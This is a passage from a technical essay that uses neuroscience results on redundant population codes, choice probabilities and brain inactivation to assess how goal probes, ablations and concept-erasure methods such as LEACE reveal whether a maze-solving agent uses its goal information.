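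Even the flipped answers don't show that the model uses these features as a representation of truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but removing the features still flipped 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. A change in what the model encoded as true should flip answers in both directions, depending on the statement. Removing the features mostly pushed the model toward "False", much as deleting part of a maze agent's activity might make it turn left more often regardless of where the goal is.

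## When many units carry the same goal information

If thousands of units in a layer carry overlapping information about the goal, an agent and a probe that read different units will still agree almost perfectly. Neuroscientists have worked out how this overlap arises and how much it limits any decoder's precision. Their results explain why a goal probe's accuracy is such weak evidence about which units the agent reads. They also suggest that comparing the probe's precision with the agent's would be more informative.

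### How a shared error limits information

A common measure of how precisely a population of units encodes a stimulus or goal is linear Fisher information, which combines the signal direction f' with the covariance Σ of the nuisance variation:

J = f'ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f'

*Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) explains that this quantity determines the smallest change that the best linear decoder can reliably detect. The best unbiased linear estimate of the goal's column has a variance of 1/J, so the decoder's threshold is 1/√J squares.

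Suppose the activity of each of N units rises by 1 when the goal moves one square to the right, and each unit has independent nuisance variation with variance 1. Averaging the units gives an estimate with variance 1/N, so the information J equals N.

Now suppose the units also share a small error. In some mazes they all respond as if the goal were slightly farther right than it is, and in others as if it were slightly farther left. Averaging cannot remove this error because all the units agree on it. If the apparent movement has a variance of ε, the variance of the best estimate rises from 1/J₀ to 1/J₀ + ε, where J₀ is the information without the shared error. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, describe this kind of variation, which adds a term along the signal direction to the covariance:

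Σ = Σ₀ + ε f'f'ᵀ, which gives J = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀)

However large J₀ becomes, J cannot exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1 squares and the limit is 100:

| Units | Information without the shared error | Information with it | Best threshold with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 0.141 squares |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 0.105 squares |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 0.1005 squares |

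Deleting half of the 10,000 units lowers the information from 99.0 to 98.0 and raises the best threshold by about 0.5%. Without the shared error, the same deletion would raise the threshold by 41%.

Shared errors of this kind arise when a large population gets its information from a limited source. For example, an early stage might estimate the goal's column with an error of about 0.1 squares and pass the estimate to 10,000 later units. When the estimate is too far right, all the later units respond as if the goal were farther right. Yang and colleagues make the same argument about the cortex, which cannot have more information than it receives from a much smaller population of sensory neurons. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, conclude that noise at the sensory periphery could have a major effect on the cortex, but other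 researchers suspect that the brain loses more information through its own approximate computations.

These correlations are hard to find by comparing pairs of units. In the example, the correlation between any two units is only about 0.01, and an estimate for one pair from 1,000 mazes has a standard error of about 0.03. Larger correlations that don't reduce the information about the goal can also hide them. Suppose half the units rise and half fall when the goal moves right, and the number of walls raises or lowers all of them together, giving every pair a correlation of 0.2. A decoder can cancel this variation by subtracting the activity of one half from that of the other. Adding the shared error about the goal changes the correlation only slightly, to 0.21 for units that respond to the goal in the same way and 0.19 for units that respond in opposite ways, but it reduces the information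 in 10,000 units from 10,000 to 99. Kohn and colleagues report that average correlations in the cortex usually lie between 0.01 and 0.2.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues concluded that no other correlations can limit information in this way. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026), Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki point out that the original proof covered only some patterns of covariance. They prove the result for any fixed population in which information rises toward a limit as researchers sample more neurons.

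### Consequences for a goal probe

Suppose an agent steers by the average of 5,000 of the 10,000 units, and an investigator happens to train a probe on the other 5,000. Although the probe and the agent share no units, both have a threshold of 0.101 squares. With the goal fixed, the probe's estimate correlates at 0.98 with the agent's decision variable, and the probe's choice probability is 0.99.

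The probe's exact weights hardly matter either. If the investigator reads all 10,000 units but draws each weight at random between 0 and 2, the threshold is only 0.2% higher than with the best weights. A great many different probes will therefore score almost identically, so picking the most accurate one does not identify the agent's read-out.

Choice probabilities for single units are no more helpful. The units that the agent reads have a choice probability of 0.545, and the units it ignores have 0.544. An investigator would need about 3 million runs to tell two such units apart. Without the shared error, the units that the agent reads would have a choice probability of 0.506, and the ignored units would have exactly 0.5.

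Small ablations also reveal little. If an agent reads all 10,000 units equally and the investigator replaces 100 of them with their average activity, the agent's threshold rises by about 0.005%. Replacing 9,000 raises it by only 4.4%. An investigator who ablates units one at a time, or even a tenth of them at once, could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the goal information in this layer.

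Writing a false goal into some of the units can shift the agent's behavior noticeably even when deleting the same units would do almost nothing. If the investigator changes 1,000 of the 10,000 units as if the goal had moved ten squares, the average of all the units moves by one square. The resulting shift in behavior is much smaller than a real change of goal would cause, which may partly explain why editing only 11 channels of the maze agent redirected it incompletely.

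### Comparing the probe's precision with the agent's

Accuracy can show that the agent leaves information unread, though not which units it reads. To test for unread information, the investigator measures the agent's behavioral threshold and the probe's threshold on the same mazes. Information is the inverse square of the threshold, so if the probe's threshold is 0.1 squares and the agent's is 1 square, only 1% of the information available in the layer reaches the agent's choices.

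Such a gap could arise because later stages read only a little of the information, or because they read it well and then add variation of their own. For example, if the agent often turns right because it misjudges the left-hand walls, its threshold will be high even if it reads the goal well. Using mazes with very similar routes on both sides can reduce this problem. Randomness in sampling the action also makes the agent look less precise, so the comparison should use the logarithm of the ratio between the two action probabilities.

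If the thresholds are equal, the agent may well use the information the probe decodes. But the case of the two separate halves shows that it need not, because an upstream bottleneck gives everything downstream roughly the same precision, including units the agent never reads.

The agent can also be more precise than the probe. In that case, the agent has goal information that the probe doesn't recover, perhaps because the information is in another layer, is encoded nonlinearly, or because the investigator trained the probe on too few mazes.

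Percent correct is a poor measure for this comparison. If the task is to distinguish two goals one square apart, a decoder reading 100 units with the shared error and one reading 10,000 units without it would both be right more than 99.9% of the time, although the second has 200 times as much information. Thresholds or squared errors show such differences.

### How much information the visual cortex contains

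Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for a limit on sensory information in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. They recorded from 273 to 386 neurons at once in each of 16 sessions with four mice. The mice passively watched faint gratings drifting in one of eight directions. The researchers measured how well a linear decoder could distinguish directions 45° apart as they added neurons to it, using many random orders.

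Each additional neuron contributed less information than the ones before it. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the correlations between neurons, information grew linearly with the number of neurons, N. They then fitted Moreno-Bote and colleagues' formula with J₀ proportional to N, which predicts that 1/J plotted against 1/N forms a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. The data fell almost exactly on such lines, which met the axis above zero, as the theory predicts if information has a limit.

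From these fits, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would be enough to encode 95% of the available information. Mouse V1 has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons. In one session, the activity of the recorded neurons alone implied a threshold of about 15°, which is within the range of 6.6° to 40° reported in behavioral studies of mice with other stimuli.

They found that the patterns of activity that accounted for 90% of the noise contained only 59% of the information about direction. Investigators who keep only the strongest patterns in a layer's activity before training a probe, as people often do with large recordings, can therefore greatly underestimate how much information the layer carries.

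Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, reached a very different conclusion about how V1 compares with behavior. They recorded from up to 50,000 neurons simultaneously in mouse visual cortex. In the most demanding test, the mice saw stationary gratings tilted between 43° and 47°, with about 1,000 trials per degree. Linear decoders had a threshold of 0.35° in V1 and 0.37° in higher visual areas. The best behavioral comparison they cite is a threshold of 29° in mice trained to distinguish orientations, almost 100 times larger than the neural thresholds. Information scales with the inverse square of the threshold, so a hundredfold difference in thresholds corresponds to a ten-thousandfold difference in information.

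Neither the properties of the stimuli nor the animals' arousal could explain the gap. In a separate task, variability in V1 also did not explain variability in the mice's choices, while activity related to behavior arose across a network of non-sensory areas. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the later stages that decode V1, rather than noise within it, limit what mice can discriminate. The finding is analogous to a goal probe that is far more precise than the agent's behavior.

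The researchers acknowledge that mice may still use this information for something other than the task. For instance, a mouse could need fine orientation signals as a first step toward recognizing shapes, yet be unable to report a small tilt. Poor motivation might also make the animals look less capable than they are. The gap is therefore strong evidence that mice use little of the available precision in these choices, but much weaker evidence that their brains never use it.

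Other recordings suggest a closer match between neural and behavioral thresholds. In *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas* (2019), Montijn, Liu and colleagues studied V1 in awake macaques and inferred a neural threshold between 0.47° and 1.20°, not far from the typical behavioral threshold of 1° to 2°. They conclude that the monkey's brain extracts the information in V1 efficiently. Marius Pachitariu, one of Stringer's coauthors, suspects that contradictory studies recorded too few neurons, according to a news item from their institute, Janelia.

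Kafashan and colleagues suggest instead that information in Stringer and colleagues' data takes so many neurons to saturate because the microscope scanned each neuron about 3 times a second instead of 30. Slower scanning adds recording noise, which can be reduced by averaging over more neurons. But this noise cannot explain the very low thresholds, because it can only remove information that a decoder could otherwise find.

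Moosavi and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings of about 20,000 neurons from each of five mice and found no sign that the information was limited. They broke the noise down into separate patterns of shared activity and measured how much each pattern varied and how closely it aligned with the signal direction. The strongest patterns aligned with the signal, which reduced the information. But the information would level off only if the signal lay almost entirely along those patterns, and enough of it lay along weaker ones to keep the information growing. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so doubling the population would increase the information by about 43%.

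Moosavi and colleagues also object to the evidence for saturation. A curve that levels off can fit data from a limited range of population sizes very well even if information keeps growing, because J₀ in the formula could be any function that increases without limit. Another method, which first reduces the activity to a few dimensions, indicated saturation even in simulated populations whose information had no limit. Kafashan and colleagues had acknowledged that only a recording of every neuron could rule out further growth. However, Moosavi and colleagues' conclusion is also an extrapolation, and it cannot hold indefinitely because the eye supplies a limited amount of information.

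The amount of redundancy matters more for interpreting a probe than whether a strict limit exists. At the growth rate in that mouse, losing half the neurons would raise the best decoder's threshold by about 20%. That is much more than 0.5%, but only half the increase that would occur if the neurons were independent.

### Where artificial networks differ

A deterministic network has no random noise, so a shared error has to come from something in the input. For example, an early layer might place the cheese 0.1 squares too far right whenever there is a wall to the left of the cheese, and later units would then have the same error. A linear goal probe could not remove it by averaging across units. But if the layer also encodes the walls, a probe that combines the wall and cheese information could correct it. The limit 1/ε then applies only to certain probes on a certain set of mazes. By contrast,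 noise in an animal's eye can destroy information that no later stage can recover.

The investigator also knows exactly what the network receives. The maze agent's input image shows the cheese's location, so the input does not limit how precisely the network could encode that location. For an agent with a narrow field of view or a noisy sensor, the investigator can calculate the best precision the input allows. If the probe's precision at some layer is lower than this, the network has lost information or encoded it in a form the probe cannot read.

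Recording is also easier, because an investigator can measure every unit in a layer and plot 1/J against 1/N up to the full layer without extrapolating. But estimating the covariance reliably takes at least about as many runs as there are units. For the maze agent's middle layer, that means more than 32,768 mazes for each goal location.

Goals in a maze also often vary in coarser steps than the orientation of a grating. If the goal can be in only four places, it can't change by a tiny amount, so the investigator can replace f' with the difference in average activity between two goals, divided by the distance between the goals. Kohn and colleagues explain that linear Fisher information remains valid for these coarse comparisons. In two dimensions, the investigator needs to calculate the information separately for the row and the column, because a layer can encode one much more precisely than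 the other.

Linear Fisher information also leaves out anything that the units encode only in nonlinear combinations of their activity. The agent's later layers are nonlinear and may use such combinations, so the agent may have precise goal information even when J is low.

### Agents with better and worse goal representations

Changing the quality of the goal information and measuring the effect on behavior is a more direct test of whether precision matters. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, ran this test on simulated robots in mazes. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories to reach whatever goal they received. They received each goal as a list of its distances from up to 256 landmarks. Earlier methods estimate these distances with a trained network, but the researchers calculated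 them exactly from the map. They also made versions with increasing amounts of error and trained new agents on each.

Exact distances gave no consistent advantage over learned ones. In nine comparisons, the exact version did better in two and worse in one, and the other six showed no statistically significant difference. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the researchers corrupted the distances to faraway goals badly enough to partly reverse their order. The success rate fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically significant.

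They then replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each goal square, which identifies the square but contains no information about distance. This made no difference either. Adding the same kind of random code for the robot's own position, however, more than doubled its success. The table gives the results in the large maze for one of the algorithms:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
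|---|---|
| Learned distances for the goal | 32.2% |
| Exact distances for the goal | 30.0% |
| Random code for the goal | 31.9% |
| Exact distance code for its own position | 64.7% |
| Random code for its own position | 71.5% |
| Learned distances for the goal, plus wave-like functions of its own coordinates | 83.9% |

Probing would not have predicted these results. A multilayer probe recovered distances from the goal's raw coordinates, a random projection and a learned representation, with scores between 0.997 and 0.999 for each. In a fixed maze, the goal's identity determines all its distances, so a flexible probe can recover them from any code that identifies the goal.

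The experiment did not test whether the agents used the goal, because every version still identified it. Nor did it show that the agents did not use distances. Each agent trained from scratch with its own code, so an agent with random codes could have learned where each goal was and worked out the distances internally. Sakib and colleagues interpret the results more strongly, as evidence that the agents extracted little more than the goal's identity. However, some of the confidence intervals are wide enough to include effects of more than five points. In one combination of maze and algorithm, success fell from 43.0% with exact distances to between 14.7% and 31.5% with corrupted ones, though the results for that combination varied widely and came from only two training runs for each level of corruption.

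Another result suggests that whether precise distances help depends on how the agent reads the goal. In most of the experiments, the network received the goal code alongside its other inputs. Using attention instead, which let the network weight the landmarks differently depending on its current state, raised success from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with learned distances. Exact distances had given no advantage without attention, but with it, success was about 27 percentage points higher with exact distances than with learned ones.

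The study also shows that a gap in precision between a probe and an agent can be misleading. An agent that received the exact goal failed in 70% of its attempts. Better information about its own position removed much of the failure, which an investigator might have blamed on the agent ignoring the goal. The form of the goal also mattered once the agent had this information, with success at 71.0% for the goal's raw coordinates and 83.9% for learned distances. Before attributing a gap in precision to unread goal information, an investigator should therefore improve the agent's other inputs and check whether the gap closes.

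## Removing the goal information

If an agent uses the goal information in a layer, removing that information should impair its goal-directed actions. Neuroscientists have tested similar predictions by temporarily silencing parts of animals' brains, usually with muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. In some well-studied cases, silencing the areas whose activity best predicted the animals' choices affected those choices least. The explanations for these results also apply to removal experiments on artificial agents.

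### Heading judgments in areas MSTd and VIP

Zaidel and colleagues studied one such case by comparing areas MSTd and VIP in monkeys. The monkeys sat on a movable platform and judged their heading after either feeling it move or seeing a pattern on a screen that simulated the motion. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 129 neurons in area MSTd and 88 in area VIP during this task. Neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but those in VIP had substantially higher choice correlations.

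The researchers compared each neuron's choice correlation with the value expected from an optimal read-out. When the monkeys felt the motion, choice correlations were about 1.11 times the expected values in MSTd, a ratio not significantly different from 1, and 2.37 times the expected values in VIP. When the monkeys saw the motion, the ratios were 1.24 in MSTd and 1.98 in VIP.

Inactivation gave the opposite ranking. In *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) injected muscimol at four sites in MSTd, two in each hemisphere, in 27 experiments. The monkeys' thresholds for visual motion roughly tripled, while those for felt motion rose by 11% soon after the injections and by 19% twelve hours later. Both recovered within two days, and injections of salt water did not raise them. Inactivating VIP with a nearly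 identical protocol did not significantly change thresholds for either kind of motion. The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues repeated the inactivation in another monkey at sites where they had found high choice correlations, and the result was similar.

Pitkow et al. (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, concluded that monkeys read MSTd nearly optimally and that VIP does not appear to influence their behavior, despite its particularly large choice correlations. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that the conclusion about VIP doesn't necessarily follow.

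### Two read-outs that fit the same data

Their model treats the monkey's judgment as a weighted average of two estimates of the heading, one from each area:

ŝ = a_M ŝ_M + a_V ŝ_V, with a_M + a_V = 1

Silencing VIP leaves only the estimate from MSTd, so the monkey's threshold then reveals how noisy that estimate is. Silencing MSTd does the same for VIP. Choice correlations add information about how closely the noise in each area follows the final judgment. If the noise in the two areas is independent, the weights follow from these measurements:

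a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) × (θ²₋M / θ²₋V)

Here β is the ratio of measured to expected choice correlations in an area, and θ₋M is the monkey's threshold with MSTd silenced. If the noise is correlated, the formula needs another term for the correlation. Nobody had measured that correlation, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tried two models of the noise, one in which information grows with the number of neurons and one in which a shared error limits it.

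The two models gave nearly opposite answers. In the first, MSTd had 0.8 times the weight of VIP, although the best ratio would have been about 2.8. In the second, the weight of MSTd was about 14 times that of VIP in size, compared with a best ratio of about 9. The table shows how both can fit, using the noise values that the researchers inferred but simpler weights:

| | VIP has too much weight | VIP has no weight |
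|---|---|---|
| Variance of the MSTd estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Variance of the VIP estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance between the estimates | 0 | 10 |
| Weights of MSTd and VIP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Variance of the judgment with both areas active | 15 | 5 |
| Variance with VIP silenced | 15 | 5 |
| Variance with MSTd silenced | 45 | 38 |
| VIP choice correlations relative to the optimal read-out | 1.5 | 2 |

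In both cases, silencing VIP has no effect on precision, silencing MSTd greatly reduces it, and VIP has higher choice correlations than an optimal read-out would produce. In the left-hand column, VIP supplies half of every judgment. Silencing it removes some useful information and a lot of noise, and the two effects cancel. In the right-hand column, the monkey ignores VIP, whose activity predicts the choice only because it shares noise with MSTd.

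Further experiments could distinguish the two models. If VIP has too much weight, partly silencing it should improve performance. In the left-hand column, reducing its contribution by two thirds would lower the threshold by 13%, and silencing it completely would return the threshold to its original value. Choice correlations in MSTd should also roughly double when VIP is silent, whereas under the other model they should change little.

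Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the shared-error model much more likely because it implies that the brain extracts about 80% of the available information, whereas the other model implies less than 1% for a population of 1,000 neurons. Stringer and colleagues' recordings weaken this argument, because they suggest that mice leave most of the precision in their visual cortex unused. Both models also predict a somewhat larger impairment from silencing MSTd than the monkeys showed, so a third area may contribute. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes the causal role of VIP as not fully resolved.

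### Motion judgments and area LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found a similar mismatch when they compared area MT, which encodes visual motion, with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). While a monkey watches a moving pattern, LIP activity ramps up or down as if it were adding up the evidence for one answer. The mean choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant.

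The researchers confirmed with electrodes that the LIP neurons had stopped firing. In a second task, the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain made them choose the target on the opposite side about 9% less often. The drug therefore affected these free choices, although it did not affect the judgments of motion.

Another part of the brain might have taken over. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as an impairment that faded during a session or from one session to the next, and found none. They also placed both answer targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere represents, which should have made it harder for the other hemisphere to help. Performance still did not clearly change.

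Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues found the effect that Katz and colleagues had missed (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, 2022). They mapped LIP in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in one hemisphere as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before.

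In most sessions, the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, even though the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth monkey received a different treatment, in doses that varied between sessions, which could have hidden such a trend. Two of the monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side at the end of a session, so they had compensated on the trained task but not in general.

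Averaging over a long session can hide a temporary effect like this. For example, a bias of 20 percentage points that shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials averages only 3.3 points across a 1,500-trial session. Since Katz and colleagues had looked for a fading effect, averaging is probably not the whole explanation. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections silenced only some of the relevant neurons, so their neighbors could take over faster. They also suggest that the motion in the earlier experiment was so conspicuous that the monkeys had less need to add up evidence over time.

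Even in the new experiments, the main effect was a bias toward one side, and effects on sensitivity were inconsistent between monkeys. The results therefore show that LIP influences these choices, but not that the monkeys rely on it to weigh the evidence.

### Choice signals before and after inactivation

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, published in June 2026, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues used inactivation to find out which choice signals could cause the choice. They recorded local field potentials, which are electrical signals from many cells near an electrode. These potentials partly reflect input from elsewhere, so they persist when the local neurons stop firing. The researchers recorded from MT in two monkeys judging motion, and from V4, another visual area, in two judging shapes.

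Muscimol impaired performance in both tasks. The researchers then compared choice probabilities before and after the injection, using trials selected so that the monkeys performed equally well in the two periods. In fast fluctuations of 70–150 cycles per second, the mean choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is indistinguishable from chance. In slower fluctuations of 30–70 cycles per second, it barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521.

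The slower signal cannot have depended on local neurons influencing the decision, because those neurons were no longer firing. This is unusually direct evidence that an area can contain a choice signal that is not its contribution to the choice. The loss of the faster signal is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues take it as a sign that the faster signal contributed to the decision. But fast fluctuations closely follow local firing, so the signal would also have disappeared if it had been feedback from the decision to those neurons.

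Inactivation seemed to reduce information about the stimulus less than it reduced the fast choice signal. In V4, a decoder using the fast fluctuations identified the stimulus with 62.6% accuracy before inactivation and 61.6% after it. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%. That drop was not statistically significant, but it left accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, so V4 is the better example of information that remains decodable in an area whose neurons no longer send anything onward.

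### What a null result shows

When silencing an area has no measurable effect on a task, the animal can do that task about as well without the silenced neurons. But as Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity," so the neurons may still contribute when they are active.

The inactivation may also have been too small. Gu and colleagues found that a single injection into MSTd had no significant effect, although four injections tripled visual thresholds. Someone who had stopped after the single injections might have concluded that MSTd plays no role.

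A null result on one task is also weak evidence about other tasks. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) reports that silencing LIP did not impair eye movements to a single instructed target. When two targets were available, silencing LIP reduced choices of the target on the affected side by 23–36% for eye movements and by 11–12% for reaches.

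Positive results need checking too, because inactivation can impair behavior in general. One of the two monkeys in that study also became worse at reaching for a single target, with its success rate falling from 81% to 73% on the affected side and from 77% to 55% on the other. If the researchers had measured only correct reaches to a goal, they might have mistaken this impairment for a loss of goal information.

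### Methods for erasing a goal from activations

Investigators can try to remove only the goal information from a whole layer of an artificial agent's network. Silencing the layer would usually stop the agent from doing anything sensible, and deleting a few units may have no effect because many others carry the same information. In amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, the investigator removes a property from the activations, runs the rest of the network on what remains, and measures how its behavior changes.

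The simplest way to do this is to delete the probe's direction. If r is the activity measured from its average and v holds the probe's weights, the edited activity is

r′ = r − v (v·r) / (v·v)

The original probe then gives the same estimate in every maze, but a new probe may still find the goal. Suppose an agent has the same activity as agent B in the read-out model, where only unit 1 carries the goal and unit 2 responds to a wall. After the investigator deletes the direction of the best probe, (1, −0.8), each square that the goal moves raises unit 1 by 0.39 instead of 1, and unit 2 by 0.49 instead of 0. A new probe can decode the goal with a threshold of 2.1 squares, compared with 0.6 before the deletion. If the agent reads only unit 1, it keeps 39% of its response to the goal.

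Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by repeating the procedure. As *C²U in RAG* (2026) describes it, the method trains a linear probe, removes the direction that probe uses, and trains another probe on what remains. The investigator stops when new probes do no better than guessing. In the example, the second round removes the remaining goal information, but it also sets both units to zero, which destroys the wall information.

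LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes every linear trace of a property in one step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the formula for a property with a single numerical value:

r′ = r − c (cᵀS⁻¹r) / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

Here c contains the covariance of each unit with the goal, and S is the covariance of the activity across all mazes, including variation from changes in the goal. After this edit, no linear probe can predict the goal with a lower squared error than a constant guess, a property that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls linear guardedness. Among edits of this general form with this property, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activity.

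When average activity changes in proportion to the goal's position, the formula has a simple interpretation. It is equivalent to

r′ = r − f′ (ĝ − ḡ)

where ĝ is the best linear estimate of the goal and ḡ is the goal's average position. LEACE estimates how far the goal is from its average position, then subtracts the change in activity that a move of that size would cause. In this way, it uses the probe's weights to measure the goal but the signal direction to remove it. The table compares the methods in the two-unit example. The method called mean projection deletes the signal direction itself:

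| Method | New value of unit 1 | New value of unit 2 | Goal information left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's direction once | 0.39r₁ + 0.49r₂ | 0.49r₁ + 0.61r₂ | 8% |
| Iterative nullspace projection, two rounds | 0 | 0 | None |
| Mean projection | 0 | r₂ | None |
| LEACE | 0.8r₂ | r₂ | None |

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes mean projection and LEACE as improvements for amnesic probing. Both methods leave the wall information in unit 2 unchanged. LEACE also preserves the part of unit 1 that the wall can explain.

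For a goal in a maze, the investigator should usually treat each location as a separate category rather than erase only the row and column numbers. Suppose a unit is active only when the goal is in the middle column of five. If the goal is in each column equally often, the unit's activity has no correlation with the column number. Erasing that number would leave the unit unchanged, even though its activity shows exactly when the goal is in the middle column. With 25 possible squares, erasing the categories removes up to 24 directions.

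Mini and colleagues subtracted the same "cheese vector" from the agent's activity in every maze. This is a kind of steering rather than erasure, because it leaves the differences in activity between mazes intact, and a probe can still decode the goal from those differences.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures edits against two standards similar to Harding's. A removal is complete if the activity no longer encodes the property at all, and selective if it leaves the encoding of other properties unchanged. The study estimates both with separately trained validation probes.

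Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of four areas. After a perfect removal, a validation probe should give each area a probability of 0.25. If it gives the true area 0.40 and each of the others 0.20, the probabilities differ from the ideal by a total variation distance of 0.15. The largest possible distance is 0.75, so one could score the removal as 80% complete. If goals are more common in some areas than in others, the ideal probability for each area is its frequency. Similarly, if a probe for whether a wall blocks the way changes its probability from 0.90 to 0.87, the distance is 0.03, and the removal is 97% selective for that property in that case.

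According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful edit may remove a property more completely but also cause more collateral damage. Kumar and colleagues noted that if a probe relies on features that merely correlate with the property, removing those features can delete the wrong information.

Even accurately removing the goal direction can weaken another feature if their directions overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that deleting one direction shortens another to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. If ρ is 0.6 for the goal and wall directions, the wall signal keeps 80% of its strength. If ρ is 0.9, it keeps only 44%. Another linear edit could preserve the wall signal completely, but at ρ = 0.9 it would have to amplify some other activity by a factor of 2.3.

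Removing goal information can also distort other properties that are correlated with the goal. Suppose one unit encodes the goal's side as +1 or −1, another encodes the side of the next step in the same way, and the two agree in 80% of mazes, giving a correlation of 0.6. LEACE sets the goal unit to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the goal's side from the step unit. When the two sides agree, the step signal shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The agent may then walk badly even if it never uses the goal unit.

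The investigator can solve this problem by fitting the eraser on mazes where the goal is independent of the next step, the corner and the walls. In the example, the covariance between the step and the goal would then be zero, so LEACE would leave the step unit unchanged. If no such mazes are available, the investigator could use SPLINCE, a variant described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. SPLINCE removes every linear trace of one property while preserving the covariance between the activity and a chosen task label, such as the next step.

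### A removal test for an agent

An investigator can test whether a maze agent needs the goal information in a layer as follows:

1. **Choose where to remove it.** Include every unit in the layer and every step of the episode, because an agent that sees the maze again at each step can recover the goal immediately. In a language agent, include every position in the text that later computation can read, not just the words that name the goal. The agent may also have written the goal's location into its own reasoning, and later layers can read it from there.
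2. **Fit the eraser.** Use mazes in which the goal varies independently of the corner, the walls, the agent's position and the next step. The guarantee applies only to the kind of data used for fitting. With fewer mazes than units, an eraser can look perfect on those mazes and fail on others.
3. **Train fresh probes.** Use the edited activity from new mazes, and try both linear and nonlinear probes. If the goal is encoded only by whether two units match, LEACE finds no covariance with the goal and removes nothing.
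4. **Measure the response to the goal.** Move the cheese from the left-hand route to the right-hand route while keeping the walls the same. Record how much this changes m, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of going right and left.
5. **Make matched random removals.** Delete the same number of directions many times, choosing them so that they account for about as much of the layer's variation as the goal directions do.
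6. **Check other abilities.** Test whether the agent still avoids walls, takes legal steps and finds its way through mazes with no cheese. Also check that probes for the walls and the agent's position still work.

Success rates are a poor substitute for the fourth step because an agent that has lost all information about the cheese can still find it by walking to the top-right corner if the cheese is near there. This habit doesn't affect the response to moving the cheese. If the move changes m by 4 normally, by 3.8 after matched random removals, and by only 0.4 after the goal removal, then about 89% of the response (1 − 0.4/3.8) depended on the removed information.

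Matching the variation in the fifth step matters because random directions in a large layer usually carry very little of it. In the maze agent's middle layer, 24 random directions would account for 0.07% of the variation on average. Deleting them would probably have no effect, so almost any other removal would look important by comparison.

Measuring m also avoids the ambiguity in the VIP experiments. If an agent gives equal weight to two estimates of the goal and the investigator removes one, the agent's accuracy may stay the same, as in the table above. But its response to moving the goal should fall by half, because only the remaining estimate changes. Neuroscientists see only the animal's choices, from which they can infer the size of this response relative to the noise but not its absolute size.

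The investigator can also remove the goal information gradually by multiplying the subtracted term in the LEACE formula by a number that increases from 0 to 1. If the agent's choices first become more accurate and then less accurate, the agent was probably giving that layer's goal information too much weight.

### When the agent still responds to the goal

If the response to moving the cheese survives, information about the cheese must still reach the output. Fresh probes can help locate it:

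| Result of the fresh probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They find the goal in the edited layer | The removal was incomplete |
| They fail in the edited layer but find the goal in a later one | The goal bypassed the edit, or later layers rebuilt it from what remained |
| They fail in the edited layer and every later one | The network carries the goal in a form that these probes cannot read |

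These results show that the agent can respond to the goal without the removed information, but it may still use that information when it is available.

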